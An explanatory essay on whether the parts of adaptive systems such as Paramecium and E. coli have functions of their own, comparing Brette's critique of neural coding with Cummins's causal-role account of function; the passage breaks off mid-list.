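# Whether the parts of an adaptive system have functions of their own, and why a part's best code can differ from the code the whole needs

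## Functions, goals and codes in a cell that swims towards food

An adaptive system adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings in a way that tends to bring about some result. Examples include a bacterium that gathers where nutrients are plentiful and a neural network trained to recognise faces. Biologists and engineers usually describe the parts of such systems (receptors, neurons, layers of a network) by what they are for. They often also judge sensory parts by how much their signals reveal about the world. The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks this habit rests on a mistake, because he holds that function belongs to the organism and not necessarily to its components. His example is *Paramecium*, a single-celled freshwater organism that finds food without a nervous system.

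In Brette's simplified version, the cell swims straight ahead. When the concentration of food along its path falls, an electrical spike across the cell's membrane becomes more likely, and each spike makes the cell turn in a random direction. The cell follows no other rule and has no map, and its turns often point away from the food.

A one-dimensional case makes it easy to see why the rule works anyway. Suppose the cell can move only left or right along a line, the food lies to the right, and each turn sends the cell left or right with equal chance. While it swims right the concentration rises and spikes are rare, say one every four seconds on average. While it swims left they come once a second. Turns begin as many leftward stretches as rightward ones, but the rightward stretches last four times as long. In a typical five seconds the cell therefore swims right for four and left for one,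 and it approaches the food at 60 per cent of its swimming speed. In general, if the cell swims at speed $v$ and spikes come at rate $r_{\text{up}}$ while the concentration rises and $r_{\text{down}}$ while it falls, the average speed towards the food is

$$v\,\frac{r_{\text{down}}-r_{\text{up}}}{r_{\text{down}}+r_{\text{up}}}.$$

This is zero when the two rates are equal, that is, when spikes are unrelated to whether things are getting better or worse. Once the cell overshoots the food, the concentration falls in every direction that leads away from it, so spikes become frequent and the cell stays nearby. In three dimensions, many turns send the cell sideways, so it progresses more slowly, but for the same reason.

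The living cell is more complicated. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* (Brette, 2021) describes how it swims in spirals at about a millimetre per second. What Brette calls a spike is a calcium-based action potential, a brief swing in the voltage across the membrane. An obstacle or a repellent chemical shifts that voltage, which opens calcium channels in the cilia, the beating hairs that propel the cell. The incoming calcium reverses their stroke, and the cell backs up, swings its front end round and sets off again. Biologists call this the avoiding reaction. It is graded, so a weak stimulus may produce only a gentle change of heading, while a very strong one may produce a long retreat and a full circle. Herbert Jennings, who studied *Paramecium* more than a century ago, reported that the cell always turns towards the side of its body away from the mouth. But it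 also rotates about its long axis roughly once a second, which makes the new heading hard to predict from outside, so Brette calls it pseudo-random rather than strictly random.

Jennings also watched *Paramecium* around a drop of weak acid, which attracts the cells. Bacteria release weak acids, among other attractants, so the acid may be a sign of food nearby. A cell that swims into the drop by chance does not change course. When it reaches the far edge, it gives the avoiding reaction and so stays in. The drop fills with cells, none of which turned towards it. Brette describes this as trial and error, as distinct from steering, because the cell acts when conditions get worse, as a thermostat does, but its turn, unlike the thermostat's action, is not aimed at correcting them.

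### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

Biologists know far more about how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* solves the same problem, down to the individual proteins. It is about a hundred times smaller than *Paramecium* and swims by rotating about six thin filaments. When the motors at their base turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a nearly straight path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, turning erratically on the spot before it starts a new run on a new heading. Runs last about one second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second, according to *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg 1988). Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. The new heading tends to be closer to the old one than chance would make it. The review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives a mean change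 of 68 degrees in a thin liquid, whereas random headings would average 90.

In a gradient of an attractant, runs that happen to lead up the gradient get longer. Runs that lead down it stay about as long as they would be with no gradient, which led Berg to call the bacterium an "optimist". In *Paramecium*, by contrast, a fall in concentration triggers the turn.

The chain of events from the outside of the cell to its motors runs as follows.

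1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the membrane. The receptors sit in a cluster with an enzyme, CheA, which is a kinase: it attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Binding suppresses CheA's activity, as *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* sets out.
2. An active CheA passes phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes a switch to clockwise rotation more likely. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.
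3. More attractant therefore means less active CheA, less phosphorylated CheY, fewer switches to clockwise rotation and longer runs.

If that were all, a cell in a rich region would run for longer whichever way it was heading. Adaptation prevents this. *Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways visualized using cryoET* (Hadjidemetriou, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) describes adaptation as a negative feedback loop. The enzyme CheR constantly adds methyl groups to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methyl groups raise CheA's activity, and active CheA speeds up CheB. When the attractant rises to a new level and stays there, CheA's activity drops at once and the cell runs for longer. CheB then slows down, methyl groups build up, and over some seconds CheA's activity returns to its original level. Because the number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration, it serves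 as a chemical record of the recent past. CheA's activity depends on both this record and the attractant bound now, so it follows changes in concentration and is largely unaffected by the level itself.

Berg describes an experiment that shows how far back a cell's memory goes. Experimenters fixed a cell to glass by one filament, gave it a very short pulse of attractant and watched which way it spun. Counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about a second, then less likely than usual for about three, and the two effects were equal in size. For weak stimuli, this means that rotation at any moment depends on the concentration over the past second minus the concentration over the three seconds before that. Mutants without CheR and CheB lacked the second phase. The memory looks longer when measured further upstream. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and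 colleagues (2021) recorded CheA's activity in 442 single cells and found that it took about ten seconds to adapt.

The comparison is one over time and not between the cell's front and back. An experiment that Berg recounts shows this neatly. An enzyme produced attractant evenly throughout a liquid, so that the concentration rose with time but was the same everywhere, and all runs became longer, in every direction. There was no "up" to swim towards, yet the cells behaved as if they had found it. Berg's explanation is physical. A fast swimmer always meets more molecules at its front than at its back, so a front-to-back comparison would make any heading look good. (The constraint is not one on bacteria in general. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* (2024) concerns bacteria that crawl slowly over surfaces, for which a comparison along the body is workable.)

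Biologists measure how well a cell climbs a gradient by its drift speed, which is its average speed up the gradient, counting movement down as negative. The 60 per cent in the one-dimensional example was drift speed as a share of swimming speed. Real values are much lower. Berg simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each and got 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of the speed of a run. Mattingly and colleagues tracked living cells in shallow gradients and found that drift speed grew in proportion to steepness, up to roughly the same figure in the steepest gradient they used. Drift speed measures only the climb, not how well a cell holds its place once it has arrived.

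### Codes and bits

Both cells contain a part that turns something it meets into a signal for the rest of the cell. A code, here, is the rule the part follows in doing so. In the simplified *Paramecium*, the code links changes in food concentration to spikes. In *E. coli*, the code can be described as the rule by which the receptor cluster turns its recent exposure to attractant into CheA activity. Other codes are conceivable for both cells. For example, the *Paramecium* membrane could spike when the food concentration is low rather than when it falls.

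One way to compare codes is by mutual information, the amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about its input. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an input $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. The mutual information between the input and a signal $S$ is the uncertainty before the signal minus the average uncertainty that remains after it:

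$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S).$$

How much information a signal carries depends on how uncertain its input is and how reliable the signal is. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so a signal that always reports it correctly carries 1 bit. A signal that is wrong one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits, and one unrelated to the toss carries none. If the coin is biased and lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" would usually be right. Even a faultless report of that toss cannot carry more than 0.47 bits.

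The efficient code for a part is the code that carries most information about the part's inputs within the limits on its signal. The limits matter, since a part with unlimited, noiseless signals could just copy everything. Suppose a membrane can either spike or not in each second, and noise plays no role. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(S) - H(S\mid X)$, and if the input fixes the signal completely the last term is zero. The information is then just the entropy of the signal itself, which is greatest when spike and silence are equally common, like the faces of a fair coin. An efficient code for such a membrane would draw its line so that half of all inputs fall on either side. (This treats each second separately. Over time what counts is an information rate, in bits per second, and for *E. coli* in shallow gradients Mattingly and colleagues put it at around a hundredth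 of a bit.)

A goal-directed code is the one with which the whole system does best at its goal, given what the rest of the system does with the signal. Two codes can have the same mutual information but differ in how well they serve that goal. If a *Paramecium*'s membrane spiked when food concentration rose instead of when it fell, the new code would carry exactly as much information as the old one for any given mix of rises and falls, since anyone who knew the rule could infer the same facts from it. But a spike would still make the cell turn. The cell would therefore turn whenever it was heading towards food and keep going whenever it was heading away, and it would end up far from the food.

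This does not yet show that the efficient code and the goal-directed code are different. The code that spikes on falls might tie for most informative and also be the best for reaching food. If no code meets both standards, there is a mismatch between the part's efficient code and its goal-directed code. Checking for a mismatch takes some care, partly because a swimming cell affects its own inputs. The cell on the line succeeded in swimming towards food 80 per cent of the time, so its membrane detected rises more often than falls. As a result, the entropy of "rising or falling?" was 0.72 bits, below the 1 bit it would have been if rises and falls were equally common.

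### Function and goal

A goal here is a state that a whole system's behaviour tends to bring about, so a single cell can have a goal without having wishes. Reaching food is a goal of *Paramecium* because cells that start from different places and headings tend to end up near food, and because the same rule will bring a cell back if a current carries it away.

A part's function is what it is for in a system. The heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but most people would say this is only an effect and not what the heart is for. Accounts of function differ on what makes such a claim true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, most philosophers of biology favour accounts that appeal to natural selection. Some theorists hold that biology needs two notions of function, one that explains why a trait is there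 and one that explains what it contributes to the organism's capacities. The entry treats goal-directedness as a separate topic, but the two may be connected. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that functions ultimately depend on goals.

Philosophers usually give functions to parts and goals to organisms. Brette uses "function" for the organism too, which makes him easy to misread. When he places function in the whole cell, some of what he means is, in philosophers' terms, that the cell has a goal, and few would disagree with that. Some of the dispute may therefore be verbal, but a question about parts remains. We can describe and measure what CheA, or the membrane that spikes, does. The question is whether there is also something it is *supposed* to do, a standard by which it does well or badly, and if so, where that standard comes from.

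Brette holds that function belongs to the whole, partly because the code that serves the cell need not be the one that carries the most information about the water. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply to his criticism of coding and defend explaining a system by taking it apart. Their defence fits naturally with a second view, that parts have functions because of their role in the whole. The third view is that parts have functions, or even goals, in their own right.

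## The case that function belongs to the whole organism

Brette argued for his view of function in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, a 2019 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that drew more than twenty published replies. He criticizes the practice of saying that neurons encode things. For example, if a neuron fires at different rates for lines at different angles, neuroscientists say that its firing rate encodes the angle. In section 4.1, Brette asks what function such a neuron could have and uses the simplified *Paramecium* to answer. In the steps below, the encoder is the part that turns a stimulus into spikes, which in *Paramecium* is the cell's membrane.

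1. No behaviour involves the encoder alone. *Paramecium* reaches food because the membrane spikes, the cilia respond, and the cell ends up in water with a different concentration of food.
2. Anyone who credits the encoder with a function of its own is therefore making an extra assumption, namely that the function of the whole divides into functions for the parts.
3. Suppose the encoder's function is to encode. Then the statistics of its inputs alone fix its best code.
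4. The best code for the organism depends also on the organism's goal and on what a spike makes the rest of the cell do.
5. The two codes therefore differ in general.
6. So function belongs to the organism, "but not necessarily to the components".

The first step is hard to dispute. Brette came to it through research on how animals locate sounds, as he recounts in the podcast interview *BI 235 Romain Brette* (Brain Inspired, 2026). One of the field's two main theories held that each neuron stands for a particular position of the sound, and the other that the average activity of a whole hemisphere of the brain stands for the position. The same recordings fit both theories, since the average varies with the sound's position and individual neurons respond in very different ways. Brette decided that the question of which theory was right had no answer, because it was about how an observer should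 interpret the neurons. He wanted to ask instead which other neurons they act on when they fire, and whether the head turns.

He also offers an explanation for why researchers make the assumption in step 2. Someone who records from a single neuron sees no behaviour. If the neuron raises its firing threshold, the only thing the researcher can see improve or worsen is the amount of information in the neuron's output, so the researcher judges the change by that. Researchers who study *Paramecium* don't need to, because the same cell produces both the spikes and the animal-like behaviour, and they can watch both.

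Steps 3 to 5 are easier to check in symbols. Let $c$ be any code that the limits on the signal allow, and let $S_c$ be the signal it produces from the input $X$. Let $r$ be the rule by which the rest of the cell responds to spikes, and let $G$ measure how well the whole cell does at its goal, for example by its drift speed towards food. Then

$$c_{\text{efficient}}=\arg\max_c\, I(X;S_c),\qquad c_{\text{goal}}=\arg\max_c\, G(c,r).$$

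Neither $G$ nor $r$ appears in the first expression, which is the claim in step 3. A swimming cell affects its own inputs, so $r$ does influence the efficient code indirectly. But once the input statistics and the limits on the signal are fixed, the goal has no further effect on the code.

Step 4 uses the cell on the line again and varies both when the membrane spikes and what a spike does. In the original cell, a spike triggers a turn. A hypothetical second kind of cell turns on its own unless spikes prevent it. As before, turns come either once a second or once every four seconds. The average speed towards the food, as a share of swimming speed, is as follows.

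| | A spike triggers a turn | A spike holds off a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane spikes mostly when food concentration falls | +60% | −60% |
| Membrane spikes mostly when food concentration rises | −60% | +60% |

For any given mix of rises and falls, the membrane's signal carries the same information in all four cells. A researcher who knew everything about the water and the membrane would still have to look at the cilia to find out which row was better.

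This supports step 4 but not yet step 5, because the better row in each column is as efficient as the other. The codes differ only if the one that best serves the goal carries less information than the most efficient one. There is good reason to expect such cases, because an efficient code separates inputs as finely as the signal allows, even when they call for the same action and the organism gains nothing from telling them apart. If turning took so long that it helped only when the concentration was falling steeply, the best membrane for the cell would seldom spike, whereas an efficient one would spike in half of all seconds. It takes a calculation to tell whether the codes differ in a particular swimmer.

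### The heart example

Brette's article also gives an example from outside the nervous system, the heart. When an animal runs faster, its heart beats faster, and electrical spikes in the heart's cells set off each beat. An experimenter could therefore estimate running speed by counting one heart cell's spikes, so by the usual standard in neuroscience, the cell encodes running speed in its firing rate. But to keep the animal alive, the upper chambers must contract shortly before the lower ones, so that blood moves from one to the next. An analysis of firing rates leaves out this timing.

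Suppose the cells in two hearts all fire 150 times a minute when the animal runs at a certain speed. In one heart the chambers contract in the right order, and in the other they all contract at once. An experimenter could learn as much about running speed from a single cell in either heart, but the second heart would pump badly. So a signal can be highly informative about something in the world even if that information has nothing to do with why the signal matters to the animal.

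### Chains and loops of causes

Both examples rest on a view about how causes are arranged. If a neuron's job is to encode, causes run in a line. The world acts on an encoder, the encoder sends spikes to a decoder, the decoder recovers the state of the world, and another part chooses an action. Brette compares this arrangement to a row of dominoes, where each falls because the one before it fell. He compares the brain to a tent, whose poles, ropes and cloth hold one another in place, so a push anywhere shifts everything at once. He thinks that brain, body and environment depend on each other in this way. Spikes move the body, the movement changes what the senses receive, and that changes the spikes.

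In the blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette describes a problem with forcing such a system into the linear scheme. Many sensory neurons adapt, which means that their firing changes while the stimulus stays the same. Neuroscientists often interpret adaptation as a way to transmit more information. But to recover the stimulus, a decoder would have to undo the adaptation, so it would need information about how the sensor had adapted. It has no way to check this because it receives only the spikes. Brette also asks why an animal would have both an encoder and a decoder if the decoder mostly reverses the encoder's work.

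He proposes instead treating the sensor, the neurons behind it, the muscle and the surroundings as one system, and asking whether the quantity the animal controls settles at the right value. He adds that an observer might search every neuron in such a system without finding one that holds either the current value or the target.

A muscle that supports a weight shows how this can be. Suppose the firing rate of a stretch sensor rises by $k$ for each millimetre of stretch, and each unit of firing makes the muscle pull with an extra force $g$. Leave noise and delays aside. A weight $W$ then stretches the muscle by a distance $x$ until the pull balances it:

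$$gkx = W,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{W}{gk}.$$

The value of $x$ results from the weight, the sensor and the muscle together, and no neuron stores it. If the sensor were half as sensitive and the muscle pulled twice as hard for each spike, the weight would hang at the same height. We therefore can't say how sensitive the sensor should be without knowing about the muscle.

The same formula is also a reason not to read too much into the tent. Even when parts affect each other in a loop, it can still be possible to say what each one contributes. The sensor and the muscle depend on each other for their effect, but $k$ and $g$ are separate quantities, and anyone who knows one can work out what a change in the other would do.

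### Allied views

The cognitive theorist Mark Bickhard has made a similar case against coding for decades, under the name interactivism, though Brette told Brain Inspired that he discovered Bickhard's work only after writing his own article. As Brette summarises it, an encoding is a correspondence between a signal and something in the world, and a perceptual system has access only to the signal. To take the signal as being about the world, the system would need an inner interpreter who already knew both the signal and what it corresponds to, but how anything could know that is what needs explaining. Bickhard accepts that encodings exist but denies that knowledge of the world could start from them. Morse code, for example, is an encoding that works because its users already know the letters.

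Bickhard proposes that a representation is an anticipation of what would follow from some action. Brette again uses the example of locating a sound, where knowing where it came from means, for example, expecting that a certain eye movement will bring its source into the centre of view. If the source doesn't appear, the system itself can detect the error. Bickhard thinks this ability is essential because a system that could never detect its own errors could never learn.

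The requirement concerns representation, but like Brette's point about function, it rules out standards that only an outside observer can apply. The resemblance is limited, because most people would say that a heart that pumps badly is failing at its function even if nothing in the body detects the failure.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek describes behaviour as interaction. Brette groups him with others who see the brain as a control system rather than a processor of messages. In a control system, what an animal senses next depends partly on its own movements. A *Paramecium* cell, for example, senses a fall in concentration partly because it has just swum away from the food.

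In *Is “the brain” a helpful metaphor for neuroscience?*, a published reply to Brette, Keijzer (2019) supports the critique and considers it alongside findings from other branches of neuroscience and biology. He thinks these findings require more radical changes in neuroscience than Brette has in mind. This agreement strengthens the case against coding as a theory of the brain, but it gives less support to the conclusion about function, because one can deny that neurons send coded messages and still hold that each neuron has a function.

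### What the later book adds

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette extended his criticism of coding to engineering concepts in general, including computation, control and optimisation. Engineers use knowledge to build an object according to a plan, whereas evolution has neither. He proposes seeing the brain as a developing community of living things rather than an optimised assembly of machine parts. Part of his reason is that every neuron descends distantly from a free-living single cell, as he points out in *The intelligence of protozoa*. He thinks a neuron should be studied as a living, adaptive system rather than as a component that carries out an operation.

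This changes the 2019 argument more than it may seem to. A *Paramecium*'s membrane is plainly a part, since it cannot live by itself, but on the later view a neuron is both a part of the brain and a living whole. Brette told Brain Inspired that living systems are the only things known to have intrinsic goals, because they must keep taking in energy to maintain their own organisation. Neurons do this too, so by his own test it seems that a neuron can have goals, even if nobody is entitled to say that its function is to encode. He clearly rejects the idea that a neuron has a function like that of a circuit board component, which a designer put there for a purpose.

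In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette rejects the suggestion that evolution could be the brain's designer. He argues that a network model can produce any logical function if someone chooses the right connection strengths, but that nobody chooses them in a brain. To program something is to give it instructions with a goal in view, and natural selection only keeps or discards random changes to an organism's structure. This is a good objection to calling evolution a programmer, but it does not rule out selected-effect functions. Those require no intention, only that parts of a certain kind survived or spread because of something they did.

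Brette says that a machine's goals are whatever its programmer sets. He told Brain Inspired that he has no firm argument against building a machine that is alive or has its own goals, but he doubts it is possible. He thinks nothing in current AI comes close, including the "agents" that companies use, which in his view have no wants or goals of their own. Because his claim is about where goals come from, evidence of how much an AI system can do would not settle it.

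This claim affects only the last step of the 2019 argument. Steps 3 to 5 need just some standard by which the whole does well or badly, whether that comes from the system's own need for energy or from a training score chosen by an engineer. The best code for a robot's sensor can therefore differ from the code the whole robot needs, just as it can for a membrane. The last step changes because, if only living things have intrinsic goals, a robot's function would seem to come from the people who built it, and would belong to the whole robot only in a derivative sense.

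### How far the last step goes

Suppose that steps 1 to 5 are all correct and that the membrane's efficient code and goal-directed code differ. The mismatch then gives a reason to drop the supposition at the start of step 3, that the encoder's function is to encode. A membrane that carried as much information as possible would serve the cell less well than another that carried less, so the membrane's function is not to carry as much as possible. But this eliminates only one candidate. Perhaps the membrane's function is to make the cell turn when the food concentration falls. The code that does this best may be the goal-directed code, and the mismatch would then measure how far the efficient code falls short of performing that function.

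Brette's claim that function belongs to the organism "but not necessarily to the components" may mean merely that a function for the organism does not guarantee functions for its components. On that reading, step 6 is correct, and few people who believe that parts have functions need to deny it. The claim could also suggest that parts such as the membrane have no functions at all, which steps 1 to 5 do not establish. According to step 2, functions for parts are an extra assumption, but that assumption could still be true.

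The table above supports what seems to me the best argument from Brette's premises to the claim that parts have no functions, though it is not a strong one. The two successful designs are on a diagonal, so the goal favours certain pairs of membrane and cilia without favouring either row or either column. Perhaps, then, only the pair has a function. But in an actual *Paramecium* a spike makes the cell turn, which settles the column, and given that column the upper row is better. Similarly, a key has a function even though the right shape for it depends on the lock.

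This argument would work better for a system so entangled that a part made no consistent difference even when the rest stayed the same. Some brain circuits may be like that. The chemistry of *E. coli* is mostly less entangled, although the cell and the surrounding water form the kind of loop Brette describes. For example, biologists can say what the enzymes CheR and CheB contribute because they have studied mutants that lack them.

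Brette's own examples also fit the weaker conclusion better. He says that people studying the heart should look at the timing of its chambers rather than at firing rate. But the timing matters because it lets the heart pump, and the heart is itself a part of the animal. Elsewhere he approves of comparing the heart to a pump, because the relations between a pump's valves and its liquid match relations within the heart. He also wanted his colleagues in hearing research to ask how certain neurons contribute to an animal's ability to locate sounds, which is a question about causal-role function. To answer it, they would have to explain the whole by breaking it down into its parts, which is the approach Barack and Jaegle defend.

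## The case that parts have functions through their role in the whole

The approach that Barack and Jaegle defend relies on causal-role functions, whose standard definition comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejected the assumption of most earlier writers that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. The fact that hearts pump explains how blood circulates, but in his view it does not explain why vertebrates have hearts. Philosophers who derive functions from natural selection think it does.

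His model is an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker may also be able to sing, but his function on the line is the task needed to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products and only one needs his task, he has a function only with respect to that product.

Cummins turned this into a definition. A part $x$ has the function of doing $\varphi$ in a whole $s$, relative to an explanation $A$ of how $s$ is able to do $\psi$, just in case

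1. $x$ can do $\varphi$ in $s$;
2. $A$ is an appropriate and adequate explanation of how $s$ is able to do $\psi$; and
3. $A$ relies in part on the fact that $x$ can do $\varphi$.

For the heart, $\varphi$ is pumping and $\psi$ is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes. This explanation is so familiar that people leave it unstated, which is why "the heart is for pumping" sounds true without qualification.

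On this definition, a function need not benefit anyone. Cummins says that enabling flight would still be a function of pigeons' wings if flying no longer helped the species survive. The whole need not depend on the part either. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, even if the right one could do this alone. A whole has a function only if it belongs to something larger. A bee may have a function in its hive, but a solitary *Paramecium* has capacities and no function, unless a biologist is explaining something about the pond it lives in.

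Brette is sure that the organism has a function but doubtful about its parts, whereas Cummins is sure that the parts have functions and usually denies that the organism has one. Much of this difference is again in wording, since Cummins would speak of the cell's capacity where Brette speaks of its function.

### What the spike is for

Cummins himself mentions *Paramecium* as a cell with fibres that he took to coordinate its cilia. His definition applies equally well to the spike. The explanation of how the simplified cell reaches food relies on the membrane's capacity to spike more often when the concentration falls, on what the cilia do, and on the loop through the water that connects the two. Relative to this explanation, the membrane's function is to trigger a turn when the concentration is falling, which is when turning helps.

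In the one-dimensional example, a typical five seconds contained one spike while the cell swam left and one while it swam right, so half of all turns came while the cell was heading for the food. Taken one at a time, as many spikes were badly timed as well timed. The cell succeeds because it spikes at a lower rate when heading for the food than when heading away, so the function belongs to the membrane's pattern of spiking rather than to each spike.

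The definition does not depend on how much information the membrane carries. If turning helped only in steep falls, the best membrane for the cell would not be the most informative one, but that membrane's capacity to spike in steep falls would still help to explain how the cell reaches food. Its function would therefore be to trigger turns in steep falls. A follower of Cummins can accept Brette's argument up to the mismatch and still say what the membrane is for. The efficient code would matter only for a different $\psi$, such as an experimenter's ability to infer what is happening in the water from recorded spikes.

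### Barack and Jaegle's objections

The manuscript of Barack and Jaegle's commentary quotes Brette as saying that function belongs to the organism "but not... to the components of this system". The dots replace the word "necessarily". With that word restored, Brette denies only that parts must have functions, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they have none. How much the commentary achieves against him depends on which of these claims it is attacking.

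They object that some kinds of function, including Cummins's, do not involve goals, so Brette can't rule out functions for parts by pointing out that goals belong to the organism. If causal-role functions count as functions, this refutes the claim as they quote it. It also has some force against the published claim. Brette had called functions for parts an extra assumption, but on Cummins's account, anyone who explains a capacity of the whole through capacities of its parts has found functions for those parts. The parts would lack functions only if no capacity of the whole could be explained this way.

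Barack and Jaegle also argue that even if functions do require goals, a part could share the organism's goal. Biologists say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, and they can still hold that these activities serve the organism's goal. But this shows only that parts *can* have functions, which someone who writes "not necessarily" already allows. "Share" is also imprecise, because a kidney that cleans blood contributes to the animal's survival without aiming at it. The blog post *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a more exact version, the goal-contribution account, as an alternative to both causal roles and selection. As its name suggests, this account ties a part's function to what the part contributes to a goal.

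Barack and Jaegle's remaining objection is to a premise, so it applies however the conclusion is worded. Brette had assumed that if a part's function is to encode, the statistics of its inputs alone determine its best code. They reply that encoding can be defined in terms of the organism's fitness, by asking how much information a signal carries about the variables that affect survival. A small calculation tests this reply. Suppose that the concentration can fall steeply, fall gently, rise gently or rise steeply, that all four are equally common, and that only the direction of change matters to the cell. If a spike triggers a turn, three noiseless codes compare as follows.

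| The membrane spikes when the concentration | Information about the input | Information about "falling or rising?" | Effect on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 1 bit | 1 bit | moves towards food |
| rises | 1 bit | 1 bit | moves away from food |
| changes steeply in either direction | 1 bit | 0 bits | no progress on average |

The usual measure of efficiency cannot distinguish between the three codes. Barack and Jaegle's version improves on it by ruling out the code that responds to any steep change. It also lets someone hold that a membrane's function is to encode without accepting that its inputs alone determine its best code. But their version still gives the same score to the code that leads the cell to food and the code that leads it away. Brette said the best code depends on both the organism's goal and what a spike makes the rest of the cell do, and fitness-relevant variables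 account only for the goal.

Brette's reply to the commentators, *Neural coding* (2019), does not directly answer these three objections, but it includes evidence that bears on the one about fitness. Species that live in the same surroundings can differ in their colour vision, even in how many dimensions it has. Brette concludes that the statistics of natural scenes cannot be the whole explanation. Barack and Jaegle could agree, since animals in the same forest may need to tell different things apart. But the example does not prove that needs make the difference, because the species might also differ in the limits on their signals. Brette concedes that it can make sense to ask about noise and redundancy in a sensory receptor, where light or sound has to become a biological signal, but he objects to extending such questions to perception and thought.

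### Minds made of simpler parts

Barack and Jaegle's more general reason for defending functions for parts is that they see no other way to connect psychology with neuroscience. They draw on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and William Lycan. Dennett proposed explaining an intelligent agent as a team of less intelligent ones, each of these as a team of still simpler ones, and so on until the members are simple enough for a machine to replace. For instance, locating a sound seems to take some understanding. But it might depend on a part that compares when the sound reaches each ear, and that part might consist of cells that fire when signals from the two ears coincide, which takes no understanding.

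Bickhard worries that coding needs an inner interpreter. A good reply is that a team of stupid interpreters might explain what a single interpreter as clever as the whole person could not. Cummins makes a similar point about computers, whose ability to solve logic problems comes from many parts that can do little more than store ones and zeros.

Barack and Jaegle call coding a perfect example of this method, because encoding and decoding are defined purely in terms of probabilities and so involve hardly any psychology. They admit that this definition leaves the content of the messages undetermined. The definition also fits awkwardly with their suggestion that encoding should take fitness into account. Researchers cannot tell from probabilities alone which variables matter to an animal, so they also have to study how the animal lives.

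Brette calls the picture behind coding "the bureaucratic model of the brain". In his caricature, each official reads a form, applies a rule, fills in another form and passes it on. Reading a form does not change it, and it may sit on the next desk for any length of time. Brette asks how such an office could keep up with events, and what the official in charge of the "orientation of the bar" form should do when there is no bar. These are reasonable complaints about a team whose members only pass messages, but they would not apply to one whose members act on one another in real time. Cummins's definition covers both kinds of team, because it requires only that the explanation describe how the parts are organised.

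One of Brette's own cases shows why it helps to insist on an adequate explanation. For decades, researchers thought that certain neurons in the lateral superior olive, a region of the brainstem, compared the loudness of a sound at the two ears, because their firing rates followed the difference. Brette reports that in 2018 Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had been recording from interneurons instead of the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas but are easy to miss because they fire only briefly. Brette blames the mistake on the appeal of the coding story. On Cummins's definition, too, a cell does not have the function of computing a quantity just because its firing matches that quantity. The cell has to do something that helps explain how the animal locates sounds, and researchers need to know where its signals go to establish that.

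### The gears and the parking lot

Brette had said that causation in the brain is circular, whereas coding assumes that it is linear. Barack and Jaegle replied in their commentary that a system can be circular overall even if the link between each pair of elements is linear, and that engineers routinely approximate circular systems by repeating linear steps. This is the only part of their commentary that Brette answers.

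Brette responds with a picture of three gears, each touching the other two, which once appeared in an advertisement for public transport in Manchester with a slogan about making the city work together. Any two of the gears would turn happily, but the three together cannot move. Gears that touch must turn in opposite directions. If $d$ stands for the direction of one gear, $+1$ for clockwise and $-1$ for anticlockwise, then each contact on the way round a ring of $n$ gears reverses the sign, and back at the start

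$$d = (-1)^n d.$$

A ring of $n$ gears can turn only if $n$ is even, so a ring of four gears can turn but a ring of three gears locks. Brette's condition for arrangements in general is that the gears can be coloured with two colours so that no two touching gears share a colour. Nobody could discover this by testing gears in pairs. He asks how studying codes could explain the difference if the working gears were a healthy brain and the locked ones a diseased brain.

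The gear example counts against the view that a list of pairwise links is a full explanation. It doesn't count against Cummins, who also requires an account of how the parts are organised. The explanation of why the ring locks is a good example of his method, because it combines a fact about the parts, that touching gears turn in opposite directions, with a fact about their arrangement. Each gear in a ring of four has the function of turning its neighbours, but no gear in a ring of three does, because condition 1 requires that the part be able to do this *in that whole*.

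Brette's other example is a parking lot with ten spaces for twelve employees. The boss notices that people who arrive early always find a space, and tells everyone to get up earlier. Arrival time does predict who parks, and any one employee who started to arrive earlier would find a space. But if everyone follows his advice, two people will still be left without one.

This example is more troubling for the study of parts than the gears are, because an experiment that changed only one employee's arrival time would confirm the boss's finding. In Cummins's terms, early arrival helps explain how one driver gets a space, but not how many cars the lot can hold. The boss's mistake is to use the fact about the driver to try to improve the lot. Researchers risk the same mistake when they alter a single neuron, or delete a unit from a trained network, and draw conclusions about how the whole could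 work better.

Replying to another commentator, Aranyosi, Brette writes that to refuse to study components in isolation "is not to deny that components have a role in the system". He wants researchers to ask how the interactions between parts contribute to the function of the whole. A role in the system, discovered by explaining how the system works, is very nearly what Cummins means by a function. Brette and his critics still disagree about whether coding is a good way to describe such roles, but they largely agree that parts have them.

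### Functions for the asking

A common complaint about causal-role functions is that they are too easy to come by. The heart makes a throbbing noise, and the body as a whole produces a "circulatory noise" to which the heart contributes the rhythm. By the letter of the definition, the heart might then have the function of making a throbbing noise. Cummins saw the problem and replied that such an explanation hardly deserves the name. In his view an explanation by parts is more worthwhile

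- the less sophisticated the capacities of the parts are, compared with that of the whole;
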